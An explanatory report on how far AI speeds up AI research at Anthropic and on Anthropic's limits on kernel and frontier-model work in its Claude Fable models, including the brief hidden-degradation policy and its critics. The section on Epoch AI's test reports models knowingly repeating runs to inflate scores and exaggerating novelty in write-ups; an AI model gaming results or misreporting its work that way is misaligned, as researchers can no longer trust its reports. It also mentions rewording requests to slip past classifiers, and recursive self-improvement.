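In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Claude "leads" 26% of that work. When Claude leads a task, it does most of it from general instructions while a person supervises.

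According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the share of Anthropic's internal AI research and development led by Claude was below 1% in February. By August, Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. To measure this, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

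These ratings come from the company's own model, and they measure who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. If Claude leads a task that still takes a week, the measure rises even though the work is no faster.

Anthropic's estimates of the pace rose during the year. In its August risk report, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and considered a higher value plausible. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling due to AI, but acknowledged early signs of a possible acceleration and a lag in its indicators.

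Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Mythos Preview in April, they typically said it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company estimated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled. METR suspects the staff's answers were too high.

### METR's assessment

METR studied the question inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

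METR's main measure was an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. It compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 until then:

| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8×) |
| Anthropic's models, other methods | 1.1 to 2.9× |
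| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, with 1.3× or 3× also possible |

At 1.9× its earlier pace, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in almost two. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72.

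The dispute is partly about which models to count. In its September system card, Anthropic interpreted the results for its public models as a single jump with Mythos Preview, after which progress continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that this explanation fails once the company's unreleased models are included. METR's lower result for all developers could mean that Anthropic underestimated its earlier models, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

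Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even so, the assessment is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own measurements, because METR saw the private data and took no payment from the company.

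METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the acceleration had reached the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models available in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR's estimate covers tasks with clear goals, of which kernel optimisation is a good example. Progress on such tasks may be faster than on research as a whole. None of these estimates shows how much kernels contributed. Faster kernels have much the same effect as extra chips, so if extra computing power doesn't explain a doubling, faster kernels are unlikely to explain most of it.

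### Can models invent new training methods?

In METR's tests, Mythos 5.1 did very well at training a small language model quickly on a limited budget, although METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models on similar tasks. But the model performed below expert level on an open-ended research project and on judging conceptual arguments, neither of which has a simple score to optimise.

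In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested AI models on a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked models to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. The target was the improvement that human researchers had achieved with SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

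GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar running times and excluded gains from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15%. The model also seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models repeated nearly identical runs and benefited from random variation, even though their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the scores. Their write-ups also exaggerated how new their methods were. Researchers would therefore have to check every result, which would take up some of the time AI saves.

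Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO in training but still didn't match the original result. So both coming up with the idea and carrying it out were difficult.

This was one project, and the models had to do all of it alone. At Anthropic, people choose the direction and correct mistakes, so AI can speed up research there even if it can't replace a researcher. The strongest models have also improved since October.

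### Could faster kernels lead to recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system helps to build a better system, which then helps to build an even better one. This can happen directly through kernels. A model writes faster kernels, which let the same chips train a stronger model or run more experiments, and the stronger model finds further improvements.

AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models, has already completed one round of this process by shortening Gemini's training. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol to optimise training systems. According to the same article, Anthropic's view in June was that no AI system could yet design its successor without human help, but that this might happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

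Whether such a loop keeps accelerating depends on how large each gain is compared with the last. If every round made development 10% faster, ten rounds would make it 2.6 times as fast. If the first gain were 10% and each later gain were half the previous one, the total would never exceed about 21%.

Gains from faster kernels alone will probably shrink as systems approach hardware limits. A system at 40% utilisation can become at most 2.5 times as fast on the same chips with the same arithmetic. Large matrix multiplications usually reach only 80 to 85% of the peak rate, so a more realistic limit is about twice as fast. Each improvement also reduces the running time that later ones can save.

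The growth in computing power gives a sense of how much these gains matter. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If a developer's total capacity grew at that rate, better use of its chips would be worth this much growth:

| Change | Gain in work per chip | Equivalent growth in capacity |
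|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's 1% saving | 1.01× | 4 days |
| Utilisation from 40% to 45% | 1.125× | 7 weeks |
| Utilisation from 40% to 80% | 2× | 9 months |
| Utilisation from 10% to 40% | 4× | 18 months |

These are one-time gains. A developer that doubled its utilisation would be nine months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but it would need a new source of improvement to get further ahead.

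Developers can get around the limit by using lower precision, designing models that need less arithmetic or buying better chips, and AI can help with all three. But new chips take years, and the other two changes can make a model less accurate. Faster kernels can also help researchers find better training methods, and the roofline doesn't cap the benefits of those methods. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

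Large-scale self-improvement would therefore have to come mostly from AI's wider contribution to research, of which kernels are one part. Kernel optimisation alone could do more for a developer that is behind. A developer whose chips run at 10% of their peak has far more to gain from an expert coding model than one that already employs a team of kernel engineers.

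## Which kernel work do AI providers restrict, and why?

Anthropic limits kernel work for certain chips in its strongest models. This is part of a wider restriction on what it calls frontier LLM development, a set of tasks involved in building the most advanced large language models. The published list of restricted tasks does not include ordinary kernels for NVIDIA GPUs. When a request falls under the restriction, a weaker Claude model answers it and the user sees a notice. Anthropic hid the limits from users at first, but stopped doing so within two days. OpenAI's and Google's contract terms prohibit using their models to build competing ones, which could apply to some of the same work.

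### Hidden limits at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model has the same weights as Mythos 5 but has extra classifiers, which are automated checks for requests in risky areas. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

Frontier LLM development worked differently. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduces the passage from the first version of the model's 319-page system card. Fable 5 would go on answering these requests itself, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective, and the limits would "not be visible to the user". The company named three possible methods:

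- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of parameters to change the model's behaviour without retraining the rest.

Anthropic gave no figure in that passage for how much worse the answers would be. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect about 30% of their requests. Organisations that develop AI probably send much more than the average, which would lower that share.

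The passage listed pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and accelerator design as examples, but not kernels. Anthropic mentioned kernels the next evening in a statement to the tech site The Register. According to Silicon Canals, the company said the restrictions covered data pipelines for frontier-scale models and kernel development for certain non-standard chips. It said it wanted to keep foreign adversaries from using Fable 5 to train competing models faster.

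### The objection to secrecy

Researchers began to object within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, as calling it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

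In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert found the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology frustrating but within Anthropic's rights. He objected to the hidden limits because users couldn't tell when they applied. Some critics also worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model properly, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

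Hidden limits are hard to detect in kernel optimisation because a normal search produces failed and slow candidates. If a provider secretly limited a model, a user would see a few more failures and couldn't tell whether the task, the harness or the provider had caused them. The user might use days of chip time on the weakened search, or publish a benchmark score that understated the model's ability.

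Anthropic's risk assessments cover the danger that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers. The hidden limits would have had a similar effect on some of those developers, although Anthropic had chosen this behaviour and disclosed it in the system card. In the first version of the card, the discussion of this danger included a footnote about the alignment of models with hidden limits. Anthropic removed the footnote once the limits became visible.

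Anthropic had hidden the safeguard partly to release the model sooner. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the explanation from the company's account for developers. Users can probe a visible safeguard, for example by rewording a request until the notice disappears, so making it robust takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly and catch very few legitimate requests.

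Anthropic abandoned this approach late on Wednesday 10 June. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 and users would be able to see this, while developers using the model through its API would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June.

The spokesperson also warned that the classifiers might block more legitimate requests. The 0.03% estimate applied to the narrower hidden limits, so it may be too low for the visible ones. The revised passage in the card contains no new estimate.

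Reactions to the change depended on what people had objected to. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considered the secrecy a serious mistake but thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help others develop frontier models. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI opposed the restriction itself because Anthropic could still use its top model for the same work.

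### The suspension of 12 June

Two days after the apology, Fable 5 went offline for an unrelated reason. On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block non-US citizens from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Techzine's *US blocks Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the government issued the order because it thought a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, could endanger national security. In response, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

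The dispute was about cybersecurity, as Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* makes clear, and did not involve kernels. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic brought the models back from 1 July with more security limits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* also announced that the company was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

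### What Anthropic restricts now

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current scope of the restrictions for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. They cover a narrow set of tasks, and the page gives three examples: distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design, and "kernel development for certain non-standard chips". Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 has no section on these limits, so the help pages are the more useful guide.

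The restriction now covers a second family of models, the main change since June. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers, but Opus 5 does not.

| Model | Limits on frontier LLM development | Model that answers a blocked request |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Yes | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | No | Not needed |

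Anthropic doesn't define "non-standard". The example for Opus 5.5 is "kernel development for certain ML accelerators", which is no clearer, because NVIDIA's GPUs are also machine-learning accelerators. A kernel programmer therefore has to guess from the examples and from the company's statements to the press. This is one plausible reading:

| Task | Likely status on Fable models |
|---|---|
| Fusing normalisation and activation steps on an NVIDIA GPU | Not on the list |
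| Speeding up attention on an H100 | Not on the list |
| Writing a kernel for Huawei's Ascend | Probably restricted |
| Writing a kernel for a TPU, Trainium or AMD chip | Unclear |
| Coordinating a training run over thousands of GPUs | Restricted, as distributed training infrastructure |
| Designing a new matrix unit | Restricted, as accelerator design |

It is unclear whether kernel work for TPUs and Trainium is restricted, because these chips are less common than NVIDIA's GPUs but come from American companies, and Anthropic uses both itself. Communication kernels are also hard to classify. A kernel that exchanges data between NVIDIA GPUs runs on standard chips, but a classifier might treat it as part of distributed training infrastructure.

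Anthropic calls its safeguards "intentionally broad", so a task that isn't on the list can still trigger a block. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) reports that during the two days of hidden limits, the research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Fable 5 was degrading its work on GPU inference. Inference on ordinary GPUs was not among the published examples then either. The cause may have been the hidden limits or an ordinary bad answer, which would have looked the same to users.

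Anthropic lets vetted organisations apply for fewer restrictions in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Neither help page describes a similar programme for AI development. A university group working on Ascend kernels can report a block as a mistake but has no published way to apply for an exemption.

### What a blocked user sees

Claude's apps automatically rerun a blocked request on Opus 5 in the same conversation. They notify the user of the switch and label the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the original request is still in the conversation at that point, it may trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it first. If the user turns off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation, and the user can reword it or send it to a weaker model.

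The classifiers check all of the model's input, including files, web search results and memory of earlier conversations. A coding agent working on an ordinary CUDA kernel could therefore trigger a block by opening a file of Ascend code in the same project.

The API does not fall back to another model automatically unless the developer sets this up. A blocked request returns status code 200, the web's usual code for success, and a stop reason that identifies the refusal. An automated kernel search that checks only for error codes may therefore record the refusal as a failed candidate. If the developer does set up a fallback, two different models may write kernels in a single search, and anyone who publishes the result should record which model wrote the best kernel.

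Anthropic also charges for some requests that a classifier blocks before the model has written anything, but only in the categories of biology, frontier LLM development, and distillation (training one model on another's output). Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that these three categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Its help page doesn't give the rates.

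Suppose a harness sends 900 requests of 10,000 tokens each and the classifiers block them all. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, the search would cost $90 and produce no kernels. If the requests fall back to Opus, the user also pays for its answers at Opus's rates, minus a credit because the same input is processed twice.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main stated concern is that it might speed up developers who take fewer precautions. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026, Section 6.1) argues that even if the company keeps the direct risks of its own models low, it may help others build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

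In February, Anthropic had indirect kinds of help in mind. Other developers could distil its models, obtain its methods through leaks or work them out by studying the models. Its commercial success could also attract investment to the whole industry and increase the supply of chips. In June, Anthropic extended the argument to customers asking Claude to write training code, pointing to recent models' ability to speed up their own development.

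The company is openly unsure how strong this argument is. In the revised system card, Anthropic writes that it remains "uncertain about the severity of these risks". In February, it didn't consider it obvious that faster AI development raises the overall risk at all, and Anthropic listed considerations on both sides:

| Why acceleration could raise the risk | Why acceleration could lower the risk |
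|---|---|
| Researchers have less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous | Democracies may keep their lead over authoritarian states |
| Developers have less time to improve their safety practices | Advanced AI is more likely to come from today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks carry less risk of dangerous goals |
| Governments and the public have less time to understand AI, adapt and regulate | Advanced AI may arrive before computer hardware becomes extremely plentiful |

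These considerations support limits on some developers more clearly than limits on all of them. If Claude sped up training at a Chinese or an American company, it would shorten the time for safety work. But helping the Chinese company would also narrow the democracies' lead, while helping the American one might widen it.

Anthropic's second reason is that its existing contractual ban on using Claude to develop competing models is hard to enforce. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that AI researchers and engineers everywhere use Claude Code, so it is probably difficult to tell which of them work for a competitor. The ban therefore mainly restrains people who care about obeying it. Classifiers also restrict people who would ignore it, whom Anthropic most wants to avoid helping.

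The company had recent reason for distrust. In February, it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, The Next Web reports. Separate classifiers deal with distillation, whereas the frontier LLM limits address requests for Claude's help with engineering.

Only national security explains why Anthropic singles out particular chips. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who argued that the US and its allies lead in both advanced chips and the highly optimised software that runs them. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to erode that lead, for example by "optimizing chips" developed by adversaries.

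This helps explain the distinction between ordinary and non-standard chips. Better kernels can improve performance far more on a chip with immature software, such as Ascend, than on NVIDIA's well-tuned GPUs, and they would partly make up for the advanced chips that US export controls keep from Chinese companies. Anthropic gave this reason to journalists, but the passage on the limits in its revised system card contains only the arguments about acceleration and enforcement.

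Commercial interest may also have played a part. Mowshowitz suspected a mixture of competition and safety. In a heading in its revised card, Anthropic refers to the original limits as "competitive use safeguards", and the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing shortly before the launch. A wish to protect its lead or a worry about careless rivals could each, alone, lead a company to choose these limits, so we can't tell from the restriction which motive mattered more.

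The limits also fit with Anthropic's position on slowing AI development. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, an Anthropic essay argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Anthropic would not pause alone, because the least cautious developers could then catch up. Limiting others' use of Claude lets Anthropic hold back some of those developers while it continues its own work.

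### OpenAI, Google and other providers

Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that terms against building competing models are standard in the industry, and the best-known contracts support this. OpenAI's terms of use prohibit customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Google has a similar ban for the Gemini API.

Open-weight developers differ on whether people may use their models to improve other language models. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 barred this, but from Llama 3.1 on, Meta allowed it if the new model's name began with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 in 2025 under a licence that permits distillation.

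A contract and a classifier can treat the same kernel differently because the contract depends on who is asking and why, while the classifier relies mostly on the text of the conversation. If an engineer at a rival AI company asks Fable 5 for a faster H100 attention kernel and uses it to train a competing model, that probably breaks the contract, but the classifier may let the request through because the kernel isn't on Anthropic's list. A student who writes an Ascend kernel to run a small open model competes with nobody, but may still get an answer from Opus 5 instead of Fable 5.

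The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks also include speeding up AI research among the dangerous capabilities that the companies monitor. The safeguards the frameworks describe for it focus on protecting model weights from theft, which doesn't limit the kernels a paying customer can request.

Some companies restrict access by country. Anthropic has never officially sold Claude in China, although developers there have used resellers and other workarounds, according to The Next Web. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in 2024. Such a block covers all work, including ordinary CUDA kernels, but doesn't affect someone who writes Ascend kernels in a country where the service is available.

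It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google or any other provider has a technical limit aimed specifically at kernels or AI development. Goldman and Quiroz-Gutierrez mention none in their reports on the June dispute. Understanding AI judged that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, even after the limits became visible, but that judgement covers all topics and dates from June. Users would find it hard to detect an undisclosed limit, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none exist.

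## Do the restrictions work, and what do they cost?

Anthropic's limits cover a kind of software work that has held back training on Chinese chips, but that obstacle is shrinking, and blocked users can turn to other capable models. No published evidence shows how much the limits delay anyone. The direct burden on users is probably small now that the limits are visible. The harder objection is that one company decides whom its model may help while using that model freely itself.

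### One kernel, many users

Kernel optimisation is dual-use, meaning the same work serves both ordinary purposes and ones that a provider wants to prevent. If an engineer asks for a faster attention kernel for the H100, the same code could help a university train a small model, a cloud company cut its customers' bills, or a rival laboratory train a competitor to Claude.

A kernel for a backward pass means the user is training a model, and code that coordinates thousands of chips suggests a large developer. But students train models too, and many kernels in a frontier training run would look the same in a small one. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that the border between frontier LLM development and other AI research is extremely blurry, if it exists at all. A provider that blocked every kernel a rival could use would have to block most GPU programming.

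### The chip as a signal of purpose

The target chip is better evidence of who is asking for a kernel than the code is. A kernel written for Huawei's Ascend chips normally runs only on those chips, and most organisations that have many of them are Chinese. A request for an Ascend kernel is therefore more likely to come from the foreign developers that Anthropic wants to avoid helping.

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 kernel requests come from such developers, and 40 of those 100 are for Ascend. Everyone else sends another 60 Ascend requests. If a filter blocks all Ascend requests, 40% of what it blocks comes from these developers, compared with 1% if it blocked requests at random. But it also blocks 60 harmless requests and misses 60 of the 100 from these developers.

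Many of the false alarms probably come from people who only want to run a finished model (inference). In June, Shen reported in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (2026) that Chinese companies widely used domestic chips for inference, but that none of the country's top models was known to have been pre-trained on them. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training. The signal can also flag Huawei's customers outside China and academics who study Ascend.

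The restriction misses developers who use NVIDIA chips. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 had been trained on Western hardware. An analyst quoted in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) said in November that Chinese companies still train on cutting-edge NVIDIA chips, either smuggled or rented abroad. Anthropic's published list does not include ordinary kernels for those chips.

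Filtering by chip also does not account for how careful a developer is. It would allow a reckless American company that trains on H100s and block a cautious Chinese university that uses Ascend chips.

### The case for limits

US export controls restrict China's access to the best chips, so developers there have to get more work out of weaker ones. Better software can do that. Blablová and Rahman ranked weak software as the second bottleneck for Chinese AI computing, after chip manufacturing. Developers complained that CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, was unstable and poorly documented. Huawei sent teams of engineers to help Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek move their training code to CANN. A model that writes good kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips could do part of those engineers' work for many customers at once.

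Optimising software can greatly increase the work a chip does. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910C chips. The team started with an open-source recipe that used 11.67% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate. Software changes raised that to 34.22%, so the same chips did 2.93 times as much work in the same time.

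Much of the improvement probably came from changes to how the team divided the model among the chips and scheduled the work, rather than from faster kernels. In the team's initial profile, communication between chips took 52% of the time that the chips spent running kernels. Even if every other kernel had taken no time, the run would have been only about 1.9 times as fast, ignoring idle time. Anthropic's restrictions also cover dividing models among chips and scheduling their work, as distributed training infrastructure.

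The profile also shows where a kernel-writing model would help most. DeepSeek's new sparse attention took about a quarter of the computing time, more than the two main kinds of matrix multiplication combined. Its kernels spent most of their time moving data and computing which pieces to fetch, while the arithmetic units were largely idle. The team built its own optimisation agent, AuraKernel, for such bottlenecks.

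Limits can be useful even if they only delay this work. Suppose a developer has 10,000 Ascend chips and could get the same 2.93-fold improvement in three months with the strongest model, or in four with a weaker one. During the extra month, the developer goes without the equivalent of 19,300 extra chips at the old speed. Governments and safety researchers also get another month to prepare. But the delay happens only once, and the developer keeps the improvement afterwards.

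That delay affects few people, if Anthropic's early estimate of 0.03% of traffic is still roughly right for the visible limits. A blocked user still gets an answer from Opus 5, which performed best of the eight models in Kundu and colleagues' matrix multiplication test. One commenter on the LessWrong post reported being moved to the older Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The commenter said that Opus 4.8 did good work and that they would not have noticed the switch without being notified.

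Mowshowitz adds in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users should compare the restricted Fable with Opus, because Anthropic was never going to release the unrestricted Mythos to everyone. This is a good defence of the cybersecurity and biology filters, since those risks had delayed the release. The argument is weaker for the limits on AI development, which Anthropic could have left out without increasing either risk.

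### How much has software held back Chinese chips?

Software problems have delayed Chinese developers and raised their costs, but they haven't made training impossible. iFlytek reportedly trained a language model entirely on domestic hardware as early as January 2024. DeepSeek had more trouble when it tried to use Ascend chips for its planned R2 model, reportedly at the authorities' urging. According to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*, the company ran into unstable performance and slow connections between chips. Better kernels could help with the instability, but the slow connections are partly a hardware problem.

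Moving to Ascend was still expensive in August 2026. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), a summary of South China Morning Post reporting, cites one researcher's estimate that the move adds at least 50% to a project's time and cost. It says the software that developers have built around CUDA may be a bigger obstacle than the chips.

By then, however, one Chinese company had completed a very large training run without NVIDIA chips. The delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0 about two weeks after Shen's article. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports that Meituan trained it from scratch on 50,000 Chinese chips. Meituan's own page, *LongCat-2.0*, says the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens without a rollback.

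These numbers allow a rough estimate of efficiency. At six operations per active parameter per token, the training took

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 295,000 chip-days for that. Meituan reports "millions of accelerator-days", so each of its chips did at most about a seventh as much useful work per day as an H100 would have. The estimate leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention, and Meituan doesn't name the chip, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from software and how much from slower hardware. Still, it suggests that training on domestic chips was possible but inefficient.

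The software has since improved. On 30 September, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six of its software projects, including libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Their view is hard to reconcile with the August estimate, but the two may describe different users. DeepSeek has excellent kernel engineers and works closely with Huawei, while an ordinary laboratory has to use what others have published.

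Chip supply may now matter more than software. In December, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said limited computing power was the biggest constraint in building the company's new M4 model, according to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in Chinese state media. Yan also said that redesigning the model and its use of hardware had made it 55 times as efficient as it was two months earlier. A chip shortage makes efficient software more valuable, which strengthens the case for limits on kernel work. But Yan's example also shows that a Chinese company can achieve large efficiency gains on its own.

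### The case against limits

A limit on one provider's best models achieves little if other models can do the same work. Open-weight models already come close to Claude on some kernel tasks, for Ascend as well as NVIDIA chips. In *From Experience to Expertise* (2026), a system using the Chinese model GLM-5.2 wrote correct Ascend kernels for 16 operations in one set of tasks. Their median speedup over Huawei's version of PyTorch was 1.54×, with a range from 0.38× to 71.41×. This shows that a developer without access to Fable can still improve its kernels, but not that GLM-5.2 can replace Fable, because the median leaves out the operations on which the system failed.

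The effect of Anthropic's limits therefore depends on how much better Fable is at Ascend kernels than Opus 5 or the best open-weight model. A useful test would give all three models the same tasks, tools and budget, and compare how long each takes to produce kernels that run at a given speed. The limits would matter a great deal if the other models took a year to do what Fable did in three months, but hardly at all if they took three and a half months. No such comparison appears to be public.

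Large laboratories can probably cope with the limits most easily. TechDefused's *Anthropic built export controls into the model itself* cites Jack Jiang Zhenhui of the University of Hong Kong, who expects Fable's controls to hurt small teams that depend on cheap ways to catch up. Jiang seems to mean mainly the limits on distillation, but the same reasoning applies to kernels, because a small team, unlike a company with its own kernel engineers, may have no other source of expertise.

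#### Lambert and Ball on research and trust

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, objects to the effect on people outside the leading companies. Goldman reports that Lambert called Anthropic's original policy "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety". In the Interconnects essay, Lambert accepts that the policy affects few users but argues that those users help the public understand AI, which makes the technology safer. Lambert also doubts that one private company will keep control of such a powerful technology, and so considers an open ecosystem safer.

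Anthropic has answered part of this. Lambert asked why the company didn't use a classifier to send AI research requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic adopted that approach the next day. It also says the limits don't affect the vast majority of machine-learning work. Most academic research uses NVIDIA GPUs, so the published examples wouldn't cover its ordinary kernels. Anthropic's changes don't address Lambert's broader point about private control.

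Safety researchers had a similar worry. According to the LessWrong post, almost none of the author's colleagues could tell whether their work would trigger the hidden limits, and they hesitated to use Fable at all. Their research included training models to be safer and studying how models work internally, which can both look like ordinary model development. Visible notices remove most of this uncertainty. The remaining burden is greatest for people who study large-scale training or unusual chips.

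Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, was mainly concerned about trust and called the hidden policy "shockingly hostile", Understanding AI reports. After Anthropic reversed course, he credited the company with correcting the mistake quickly and regarded its other safeguards as crude but necessary for now, according to Mowshowitz. His case is therefore much stronger against secret limits than against the current ones.

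#### Howard on unequal access

Jeremy Howard objects that Anthropic can still use its top model itself, and this objection applies to visible limits as much as to hidden ones. He expects this arrangement to advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes his alternative, in which the laboratory with the top model agrees not to use it for frontier AI while everyone else may. Howard wrote that "by definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance."

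That holds only until another laboratory catches up. If the second-ranked laboratory used the top model to build a better one, it would become the leader and have to stop in turn. Development might be slower than today, but it would continue, with more companies close to the front. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether the leader was keeping its promise, since its staff could use the model internally.

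Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied to Howard directly. It has refused to slow down on its own, which suggests it would reject his proposal, but that doesn't remove the imbalance. If the limits work, they increase Anthropic's advantage over everyone they cover, and nobody outside the company has a say in how it uses that advantage.

Restrictions can also weaken a provider's influence. *Open platforms beat power plays*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that Anthropic's limits and the US government's suspension of Fable pushed businesses and countries to look for AI that nobody else can switch off. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that restricted access will make Chinese open-weight models more attractive, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on one. The suspension probably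 did more than the kernel limits to push users towards alternatives, because it cut off all users at once.

### What export controls cover

US export controls apply most clearly to chips. China Money Network reports that Washington bars the sale of NVIDIA's two most advanced chip families, Blackwell and Rubin, to China. In 2026 it allowed some sales of the older H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The controls depend on where a chip goes rather than who uses it, so a company in Shenzhen can legally rent NVIDIA chips in a Malaysian data centre.

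The rules also reach some software and technical help:

- Software and technical information: The main US export regulations cover both, but generally not code that anyone can download. A published kernel can therefore travel freely. Huawei has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019, so an American supplier generally needs a licence to send it even ordinary unpublished software.
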